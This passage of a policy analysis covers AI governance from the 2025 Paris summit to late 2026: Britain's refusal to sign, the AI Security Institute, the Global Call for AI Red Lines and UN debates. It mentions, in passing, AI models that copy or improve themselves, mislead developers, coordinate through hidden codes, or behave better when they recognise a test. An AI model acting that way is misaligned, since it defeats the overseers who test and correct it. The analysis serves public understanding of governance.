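Britain signed up to two other initiatives in Paris, and the government's spokesperson and Twycross mentioned them when explaining the refusal. One was the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France started with the UN's environment and telecommunications agencies. *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), from Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, names nine participating countries, including Britain, Germany, Kenya and South Korea, and says that Microsoft and Nvidia supported the initiative. The coalition's members want to keep sustainability on the agenda of future summits. So Britain did not object to environmental language as such. UKAI, a trade body, seems to have missed this. It cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it wondered how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need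 for more energy.

The other was *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a paper from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre but no American or Chinese agency. The paper describes how attackers can poison an AI system by altering its training data or internal parameters, extract confidential data from it, or evade it by feeding it altered inputs. The agencies advise organisations to match a system's autonomy to the risk, and to "limit the use of AI systems for the automation of critical actions" on other computer systems.

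The advice about critical actions is one recommendation in a checklist rather than a limit, and the agencies disclaim responsibility for any harm from the document's use. The paper is almost entirely about protecting AI systems from attackers. The agencies spend about a paragraph on how attackers might use AI, then leave the subject to other work that covers it. The paper therefore did little to answer the harder questions about national security that Britain had found missing from the main statement.

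### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the government had set up the institute to test frontier models. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

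Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the British government may have renamed the institute, whose work wasn't changing, to align its messaging with its American allies. They quote Kara Frederick, who later became a special assistant to President Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Dropping bias and free speech also removed two subjects on which Vance had just attacked the Europeans. But putting "security" in the name fits the official explanation for not signing equally well, since the government had complained about the lack of national security in the Paris text.

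A letter that Kyle sent ten days later is more informative about limits than the name. Kyle (2025) explained the change to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee and cited the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that the Paris summit had largely ignored. He wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. So a British minister was still describing something close to loss of control two weeks after the summit's joint statement had left it out. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and was still responsible for studying the risks from advanced AI and testing ways to reduce them.

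Britain had put £100 million into this work, far more than the equivalent American or EU efforts received. Having already spent that money is better evidence that Britain takes the dangers seriously than a signature in Paris would have been. It doesn't show that Britain would forbid anything, since a government can test models for years without blocking any of them.

### Was London following Washington?

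The British government denied that it had declined to sign because of the US. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a Downing Street spokesperson told the BBC. Asked the same question on television, the minister Alex Norris said "that's not how we make decisions".

The timing makes the denials hard to accept in full. American objections to the wording had become public by the Monday of the summit, when Kyle told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force". A day later, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the prime minister's spokesperson said they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". Someone in Downing Street had almost certainly read the news by then. The idea of following the Americans had also been raised before. When Transformer published the draft, Herbie Bradley,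 who used to work at Britain's AI Safety Institute, said that signing would not be in the Trump administration's interest, and that Britain should then strongly consider declining too.

Britain also had a motive to follow the United States. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and London was trying to stay on good terms with him while moving closer to the EU. Ritchie and colleagues mention fear of losing American investment as one possible reason for the government's slowness to regulate AI at home. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, assume that Britain followed the United States. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* says the refusal appears to be partly due to strategic alignment. These are outsiders' judgements, however.

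Some evidence suggests that Britain was not trying to please Washington. It signed two initiatives that the United States did not join, one of them on sustainability, which was supposedly among the subjects that had put the Americans off. In July, Twycross was still promising AI legislation, even though the US administration had denounced regulation in Paris. But Britain's refusal made headlines around the world, while the sustainability coalition it joined did not. If London wanted some credit in Washington while giving up as little as possible, refusing a nonbinding statement and quietly joining France's side projects would have been a good way to get it.

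Britain probably refused to sign because the United States did. Britain agreed with "much" of the text, and a government that finds a harmless text too thin can sign it and say so. Once the United States had refused, signing would have separated Britain from its main ally, and refusing no longer meant standing alone. Britain's official reasons may well have been sincere, but not enough to keep it from signing if the United States had signed.

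### What a refusal can show

Under the invented figures for a vague declaration, a refusal should halve the odds that a government would accept limits. Those figures rest on the assumption that governments refuse because they dislike limits, which does not hold for Paris. A government opposed to every restriction on AI could have signed the statement without risk, and one that wanted restrictions could have refused because the statement was too weak. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign for roughly that reason. If governments willing to accept limits are as likely to refuse a text as unwilling ones, a refusal leaves the odds unchanged.

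The American reasons for not signing point fairly clearly to opposition to international rule-making as such. If the official who spoke to the Financial Times was right, the United States objected to a passage that made coordination a priority but laid down no rule. A government that objects to that is unlikely to give an international body authority over OpenAI or Google. Vance's speech is stronger evidence, because he publicly vowed that America "will not accept" foreign pressure on its companies, and that vow is specific enough for voters and companies to notice if the administration breaks it. American officials later took a similar position at the United Nations.

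This inference also has limits. Vance left room for international rules that help American companies sell AI abroad. He rejected other governments' constraints on those companies, and his only examples were European laws on privacy and online content. Someone could hold all of his views and still support a narrow ban, such as one on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, particularly if the United States had written it. The refusal is also evidence about only one administration. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called Vance's speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from its approach.

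Britain's position remains ambiguous. Its stated reasons suggest that it wanted a tougher text on security, but the "too restrictive" remark suggests that it wanted a looser one. Its record at home doesn't settle the matter. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A year later this was still an "ambition", and Twycross wrote that any law had to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". British legislation therefore depended partly on international agreement, although Britain had declined to join one five months earlier on the grounds that it wasn't clear enough.

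### China's signature

China's decision to sign was unsurprising, though Hallam reports that it surprised some observers. China had already signed the more alarming Bletchley Declaration, and it gave up nothing by signing in Paris. The signatories also backed work at the United Nations, where China has a veto in the Security Council. The timing suited China too, because it signed alongside France and India, without the United States, on the day that Vance warned governments against authoritarian partners.

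China stayed out of the Seoul statement in which ministers promised to work on thresholds, but one absence is weak evidence of a pattern, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai did sign the company commitments at Seoul, which went further. According to CSIS, around the time of the Paris summit China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though it works somewhat differently from the British and American ones. Setting up such a body takes more effort than signing a statement, but how much it reveals about China's willingness to accept limits depends on whether it can ever hold back a Chinese developer.

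## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of fewer than 200 words, on 22 September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit. It urged governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. No summit declaration had contained such prohibitions. Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which had consulted experts before the Paris summit and surveyed civil society after it; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

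Governments' response to the Global Call for AI Red Lines is worth following because the letter contained a specific demand and a date by which to judge whether it had been met. The letter itself came from campaigners, so it is not evidence of what governments will accept.

### The demand and its deadline

The campaign launched its letter during the week when world leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), records that the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the letter that morning at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. According to The Verge Today, she mentioned it while calling for an end to "Big Tech impunity". The speech gave the letter a large audience but no formal standing, since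 only member states can put a proposal to the Assembly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, told reporters that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

The letter's one demand is an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with governments "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Under its proposal, the red lines would be clear and verifiable, and would build on existing frameworks and company pledges so that every provider of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds. Such an agreement would do well on all five questions one can ask of a diplomatic text, and far better than anything the summits produced.

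The campaign's supporting documents are less demanding. Its essay on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes the goal as a "political agreement", which need not be legally binding. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, sets out a staged plan. Willing countries would raise red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), and the UN's new scientific panel could publish a brief on which lines are technically clear. States could endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and refine them at a UN dialogue in July. By December, either the General Assembly would welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

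Governments that followed this plan exactly would end 2026 at the start of treaty talks, with nothing yet operational or enforced, and so would miss the letter's deadline. Although people signed the letter and not the plan, the plan is more realistic and therefore a fairer standard for judging governments.

### Uses and behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines website gives examples of both use red lines and behaviour red lines. Its use red lines would prohibit:

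- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to take critical decisions in commanding them;
- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct);
- systems that pass themselves off as human;
- generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

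Its behaviour red lines would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

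Some subjects call for both a use red line and a behaviour red line. In the campaign's essay, a use red line on impersonation would forbid people to direct an AI system to mimic someone. A behaviour red line would require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when a user orders them to. Police could enforce the first rule by catching impersonators after the fact, but developers would have to show in advance that their systems will comply with the second. The campaigners want proof in advance because fines and prison sentences cannot undo an irreversible loss of control.

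The campaign's website presents these lines as examples, without endorsing any of them, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That made the letter easy to sign, since people who care only about autonomous weapons and people who care only about self-improving AI could both support it. It also means that a signature does not show which limit the signatory would accept. A separate statement in October 2025 did name a prohibition, on developing superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the red-lines letter because he thought that people had done too little about the risks. However, he explained in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the letter's warning that AI could far surpass human capabilities, and that he had a different view of what current models are doing.

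Earlier drafters had been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists look for common ground. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines for AI behaviour. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. That September, after meeting again in Venice, the scientists warned that loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Fortune (2024) reported that they wanted countries to set up authorities to respond to AI incidents.

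The 2025 campaign adopted much of the Beijing list and added uses such as surveillance and impersonation. Adding these uses brought in human rights groups and others who had not been part of the scientists' discussions, but it also moved the campaign away from a short list that Chinese and Western experts had already agreed on.

### Who signed

At its launch, the campaign listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. They included nine former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. Ten Nobel laureates also signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. By mid-2026 the campaign's website claimed more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The totals overlap a little. For example,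 Edetaen Ojo signed both in his own name and for the organisation he directs, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

The headline of Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) overstated the signatories' standing, because the heads of state and government whom the campaign advertised had all left office. The website names about 65 of the individual signatories, none of them a sitting head of state or government. There is probably none among the rest either, since the campaign would hardly have left out a serving president. No government signed as an organisation. The listed signatories closest to state power are a few serving politicians and officials: two members of the European Parliament, a vice president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, two members of the House of Lords,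 a Californian state senator, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister.

This shouldn't be given too much weight, because the campaign invited prominent individuals and organisations to sign a letter addressed to governments. But a sitting leader who wanted red lines would have risked very little by signing or publicly backing the letter, since it didn't name any specific red lines.

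The laboratories were better represented. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* noted signatories from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. By mid-2026 the list also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing was a bigger concession for these people than for a retired president, because the agreement would restrict their employers. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, signed as a company.

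No chief executive of a leading laboratory appears among the published signatories, though three of them soon backed something similar. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* reports that around the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted minimum shared standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it possible to have a global treaty with enforcement that China would sign. Chief executives can make such statements without slowing anything down, because governments would still have to write the treaty.

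### What the precedents bind anyone to

The campaigners argue that governments would not be starting from scratch, and three of their precedents carry most of the weight.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a real red line, with a fairly clear meaning, from the two states that matter most. But it is a political understanding that the two governments announced after a meeting. It creates no legal duty, and neither side can check what the other has automated. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The campaign also overstates the agreement. Its example of a red line covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority, and its website says the two countries have already agreed to that broader principle.

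The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) has many more supporters. All 193 member states of the UN's cultural and scientific agency adopted it, and it rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Members have to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done, but it is not a treaty and they have no legal duty to follow it. No inspector can decide that a particular camera network amounts to mass surveillance. The United States was not among the 193, because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026, the same date as the red-lines deadline.

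The Seoul pledges do not bind any state. The campaign rightly notes that some companies have written red lines into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for instance, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But companies can rewrite their frameworks. CeSIA reported that in February 2026 Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure and abandoned its promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures. That promise had been among the clearest commitments to stop that any developer had made.

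The nuclear understanding sets a clear limit but has no verification. The UNESCO text has many adherents but its limit is vague, and the Seoul pledges include some usable thresholds, though the companies can change them. The campaign wants clear, verified and widely adopted limits that companies cannot change. Binding rules exist in the EU's AI Act and in a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, but the convention is deliberately technology-neutral and sets no limit on the capabilities of frontier models.

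The historical precedents vary just as much. For its launch, the campaign highlighted agreements on biological weapons and human cloning. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty with no body to verify compliance. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning is not binding, and the General Assembly passed it in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The campaign's website also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a much better model. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But that treaty took over a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force, whereas the campaign gave governments 15 months.

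### Can anyone define a red line and check it?

Critics usually complain that red lines are vague, and the campaigners accept that a vague one is useless. In their essay, they propose that experts first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. They admit that this is hard for a red line against AI systems that seek power, because a system that looks for more computing time to finish a user's task is also gaining resources. They think self-replication is easier, because it involves identifiable actions.

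That is right for copying but less so for self-improvement, which their definition of self-replication also covers. A system either has or has not copied itself to a new server, but improvement comes in degrees, and AI systems already take part in it. In June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025. Anthropic's managers presumably approve of this, so a rule against improvement "without explicit human authorization" would not restrict it, however fast the improvement.

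Verification is harder still. The campaign's essay says developers probably can't prove that today's language models will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. It adds that a full analysis would probably show that the models do cross the line, because developers train them to imitate people and users keep finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. The campaigners reply that this is the developers' responsibility. Regulators require nuclear plant operators to demonstrate an extremely low risk of failure, whether or not the operators know how to build such a plant. The campaigners say AI developers who cannot meet the standard should redesign their systems.

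Requiring developers to prove what a model will never do is a consistent position, but if regulators applied the rule strictly, companies might have to withdraw most of the leading models or never release them. This is hard to reconcile with the website's claim that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. Governments could promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons without giving up much, but accepting this standard of proof would be a large sacrifice, especially for those whose companies lead the field. The campaigners could soften the standard, for example by accepting tests from independent evaluators, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

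Another worry is that red lines would stop innovation. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society raised this with the physicist Anthony Aguirre at AI Safety Connect, an event in New York where campaigners presented the letter. Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. He compared AI to branching paths rather than a train on a single track that people can only speed up or slow down. His argument works for narrow prohibitions, which leave most paths open, but it doesn't address the concerns of a company that would have to take its main product off the market.

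### Red lines without the great powers

Semafor predicted at the launch that the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact red lines, and expected such appeals "to remain unaddressed". Washington has done nothing since to disprove this. Brookings reviewed the diplomatic meetings of summer 2026 and found a widening divide between the two countries. It also reported that China aspired to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

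The campaigners reply that rivals can still share an interest in avoiding disaster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they backed the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. That is true, but the superpowers joined those treaties because they wanted them, and the question is whether Washington and Beijing want this one. In its account of events since the launch, the campaign's website also cites Chinese premier Li Qiang, JD Vance and Pope Francis as supporters of binding international guardrails. But Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance, after his speech in Paris, is at best an unlikely ally.

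The other reply is that middle powers can go ahead on their own, as they did with the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. The landmine ban is the more hopeful precedent. It meant fewer mines even without the largest powers, because many other armies used them. But very few countries have a frontier developer, so a treaty on self-replicating models that left out the United States and China would restrict almost nobody who could build one.

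Countries without a frontier developer control large markets and could demand proof of safety before a model enters them, which might restrict what frontier companies can sell. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the analyst Anton Leicht's opposing argument that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The paper also found that existing prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The middle powers are thus better prepared to agree on use red lines than on the behaviour red lines that most concern the scientists.

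### Six workshops and six domains

After the launch the organisers tried to fill in the list they had left blank. They held six workshops in five countries within about six months: in New York, London, Singapore and New Delhi, and twice in Paris. They also spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines, the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

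- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The best record of such a discussion is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which covers a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The London report has seven domains instead of six. It combines manipulation and children's safety into one domain, and adds one for AI control of critical infrastructure and another for human rights and justice. The organisers warn that the specific red lines in the report "do not represent full consensus". The workshops were also not fully independent, because the same campaign convened them on the same question. The overlap in domains suggests that experts who worry about red lines have similar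 concerns. It is weaker evidence about governments, although some sent representatives.

The shorter list of six domains also has no obvious place for political surveillance, which came under human rights in London. Yet surveillance is the subject on which the campaign could point to a text that 193 states had already adopted.

Participants in London discussed specific prohibitions, including bans on AI systems that update their own parameters in real time, on advanced models having direct access to the hardware they run on, and on hidden codes that let AI systems coordinate without people noticing. They also listed obstacles in each domain. A government could claim that a weapon is under human control when the human merely approves whatever the machine recommends. Companies and governments might invoke national security to avoid a limit. Participants noted that a threshold for self-improvement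 would look arbitrary because AI systems were already helping to train other AI systems. Any universal line on loss of control would need the United States and China to coordinate.

Less than three months after the letter demanded an international agreement within 15 months, participants broadly agreed that the most practical course was to build red lines gradually into public procurement, sectoral rules, model laws and existing coalitions rather than wait for an ambitious treaty. Although most were sympathetic experts, they thought governments were likely to avoid binding constraints and did not expect them to do what the letter asked.

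The later meetings moved towards practical detail. The workshop in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 was to look for places where red lines were already forming, according to AI Safety Connect's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. At UNESCO in Paris that month, participants "reached consensus on political bottlenecks", according to Segerie's CV (2026), meaning that they agreed on the obstacles. In March, Segerie helped bring together staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories to compare their risk thresholds and discuss harmonising them. That meeting may matter more than it appears to, because if the companies used the same definitions, governments could adopt them.

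By July, two of the campaign's supporters, Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, were co-chairing the UN's scientific panel on AI (UN Geneva, *AI Governance*, 2026). This let them influence what the panel said about red lines, but not how states responded.

### The appeal on children

Governments have moved furthest on children's safety, and the red-lines campaign was not the main reason. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, 88 organisations and 37 individuals signed 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026). 5Rights, a children's rights group, coordinated the appeal, according to its press release, *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. The two efforts are linked through Beeban Kidron, who founded and chairs 5Rights and had signed the red-lines letter, and Iliadis, who signed the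 children's appeal as an individual.

The signatories wanted governments to keep AI systems away from children unless the companies had designed them to respect children's rights and an independent party had shown they were safe. They also asked for bans on manipulative design that exploits children's vulnerabilities. Most of this is closer to licensing than to a red line, because a company could sell a product once it met the conditions. But the demand does specify who has to prove what. It also rests on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every state has ratified (the United States is the exception), so the signatories could argue that governments already had a legal duty to act.

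States responded within days. On 10 July France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition of 18 countries and several UN agencies. Its aim, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026), is AI systems that are safe for children and respect their rights. The UN Secretary-General also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. Neither the coalition nor the pledge is a binding prohibition, but a group of governments publicly took up one of the campaign's six domains. The public already supports limits in that domain, and governments can act there without asking any company to stop making its models more capable.

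### A narrower request in September 2026

On 24 September 2026, a year and two days after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society issued a statement with AI Safety Connect, "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic had warned in June that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In early September Pachocki, who had by then signed the original letter, warned that AI was getting close to it and urged the industry to slow down, according to *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor.

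This time the organisers did name a limit, asking governments in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to restrict recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold. An independent authority could enforce it, including for models that a company uses only internally. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish their findings. Governments would also prepare for a crisis, with the means to shut systems down.

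The September proposal is softer than a red line, which holds under all circumstances, because governments could lift the threshold once the work was safe. But it is stricter about who can approve the work. The campaign's earlier example forbade self-improvement only "without explicit human authorization", which any company can give itself. Under the September proposal, a company's own approval would not be enough. The proposal also directly affects the everyday work of the leading laboratories, so a government that adopted it would be giving something up.

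Far fewer people had signed it than the original letter. Four days after publication, it had the support of 22 organisations and nine individuals, none of them a former president or a Nobel laureate. This is partly because the original letter had its famous names ready at launch. Another reason may be that it is easier to collect signatures for red lines in general than for a particular one.

The organisers mentioned their deadline of the end of 2026 in the statement but did not renew it. They now asked governments to "open negotiations" on thresholds and on an authority that could verify them. They also welcomed a call for AI to remain under human control, which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed that week, and urged others to join it. The campaign's original plan had envisaged a coalition of willing states for the end of the year, but that coalition was to launch treaty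 negotiations. The leaders had evidently not begun any, since the organisers were still asking for them.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the letter's deadline, governments have not concluded an international agreement that makes red lines operational and enforces them. Opening negotiations tomorrow would satisfy the campaign's plan, but governments would still miss the deadline. The last event on the calendar that The Future Society published after its London session is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The host is the United States, whose representative in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright.

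## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 to July 2026

On 26 August 2025, four weeks before the red-lines campaign began, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every country. Neither can set or enforce limits on AI. No government called for a vote on the resolution, but when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members six months later, the United States demanded a vote and opposed the appointments.

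### What the two bodies may do

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can write that a kind of system is dangerous, but presumably not that governments should ban it. They may also publish briefs on particular themes, which seems to leave room for the brief on red lines that the campaigners wanted. To protect the Panel's independence, the Assembly barred UN employees from membership, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

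The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet there to discuss cooperation and compare experience. The Assembly listed seven topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight and open-source models, but the Dialogue's stated purpose is to support development and close digital divides. At the end of the first meeting, two co-chairs write a summary. Governments don't negotiate the text or have to agree to anything in it.

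The second Dialogue, in 2027, should go slightly further, as its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on technology in which the Assembly first decided to set up both bodies. During that review, in the session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

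The resolution does no more to limit AI than the Bletchley Declaration did. It is more precise, but only about procedure. It contains no red line or threshold, and it assigns nobody to check what governments or companies do.

It also leaves out military AI, and negotiators tightened that exclusion during the talks. A June 2025 draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. By 17 July, the fourth revision described the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves as "limited to the non-military domain", as does the final resolution. That puts two of the red-lines campaign's examples, AI control of nuclear launches and weapons that kill without human control, outside the remit of both bodies. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by the UN information office UNRIC, nonetheless describes the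 Panel as an early warning system against threats such as AI in autonomous weapons.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes separate UN talks in which a group of governmental experts is discussing a binding instrument against autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Those talks are closer to a prohibition than anything in the Panel's or the Dialogue's mandate.

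The lack of a vote in August is weak evidence of how governments feel about limits, since they were agreeing to read reports and hold meetings. The American silence on the AI resolution is more interesting, because Washington was willing to object to resolutions it disliked. According to the UN's summary of the same morning's meeting, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

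### The Security Council debate

On 24 September 2025, two days after the red-lines campaign began, South Korea's president chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council and mentioned the campaign's letter. He also said that countries might not trust each other, so any agreement on AI would need better verification technology.

Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said his government totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI". That wording appears in both the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and its press summary. But *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025), an account for an arms control journal, has him rejecting "centralized control and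 global governance". Klare's version rules out international governance, while the UN's leaves room for a decentralised kind.

In the same speech, Kratsios praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", so he was not against governments making deals with each other. But he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. The United States had signed a declaration at Bletchley that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Kratsios has little reason to give anything up to prevent the worst version of that harm, since he regards concern about it as an ideological fixation.

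In apparent contrast, President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention still has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001.

Trump's proposal and Kratsios's speech are compatible if the proposal was to use AI to inspect for biological weapons. Trump did not propose restricting any AI model, even one that could help someone make a pathogen. He also wanted the United States to lead the effort, whereas Kratsios objected to control by international bodies. The two positions would be harder to reconcile if anybody tried to build the system. Russia and China would not trust an American AI to judge their laboratories unless they could examine how it worked,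 and somebody would have to settle disputes about its findings. That would probably require an international body with some authority over an AI system. The proposal is therefore modest evidence that this administration can accept verification of weapons, but no evidence that it would accept verification of frontier AI.

China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI. But much of his speech was about access to the technology. He criticised countries that build "high fences around a small yard", which is how Chinese officials usually refer to American export controls, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

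Russia's representative warned that a race to develop AI without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. Yet he thought it premature for the Council to discuss military AI. According to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, Russia has long held that the Council would be duplicating work done elsewhere. The representative also dismissed the meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as unrepresentative, and complained of a regulatory system that "explicitly divides AI applications into good and bad", as any red line does. Russia welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue, which make no such division.

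Britain's David Lammy said that superintelligence was on the horizon and warned of novel chemical and biological weapons. His answer was "resilience", which he explained as learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. Klare lists him among the speakers who called for formal measures to control military AI, which is generous because he spoke only of an opportunity to build "new safeguards and guardrails". France's representative was more specific, saying that weapon systems operating without human control should never make life-or-death decisions and supporting work on an international instrument to regulate such weapons.

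Two of the Security Council's five permanent members, China and France, backed something like a red line on one use of AI, autonomous weapons. None of the five proposed a limit on what a frontier model may be able to do, not even the two whose representatives had just described the technology in the most dramatic terms. The Council took up AI again in 2026.

### The launch of the Dialogue

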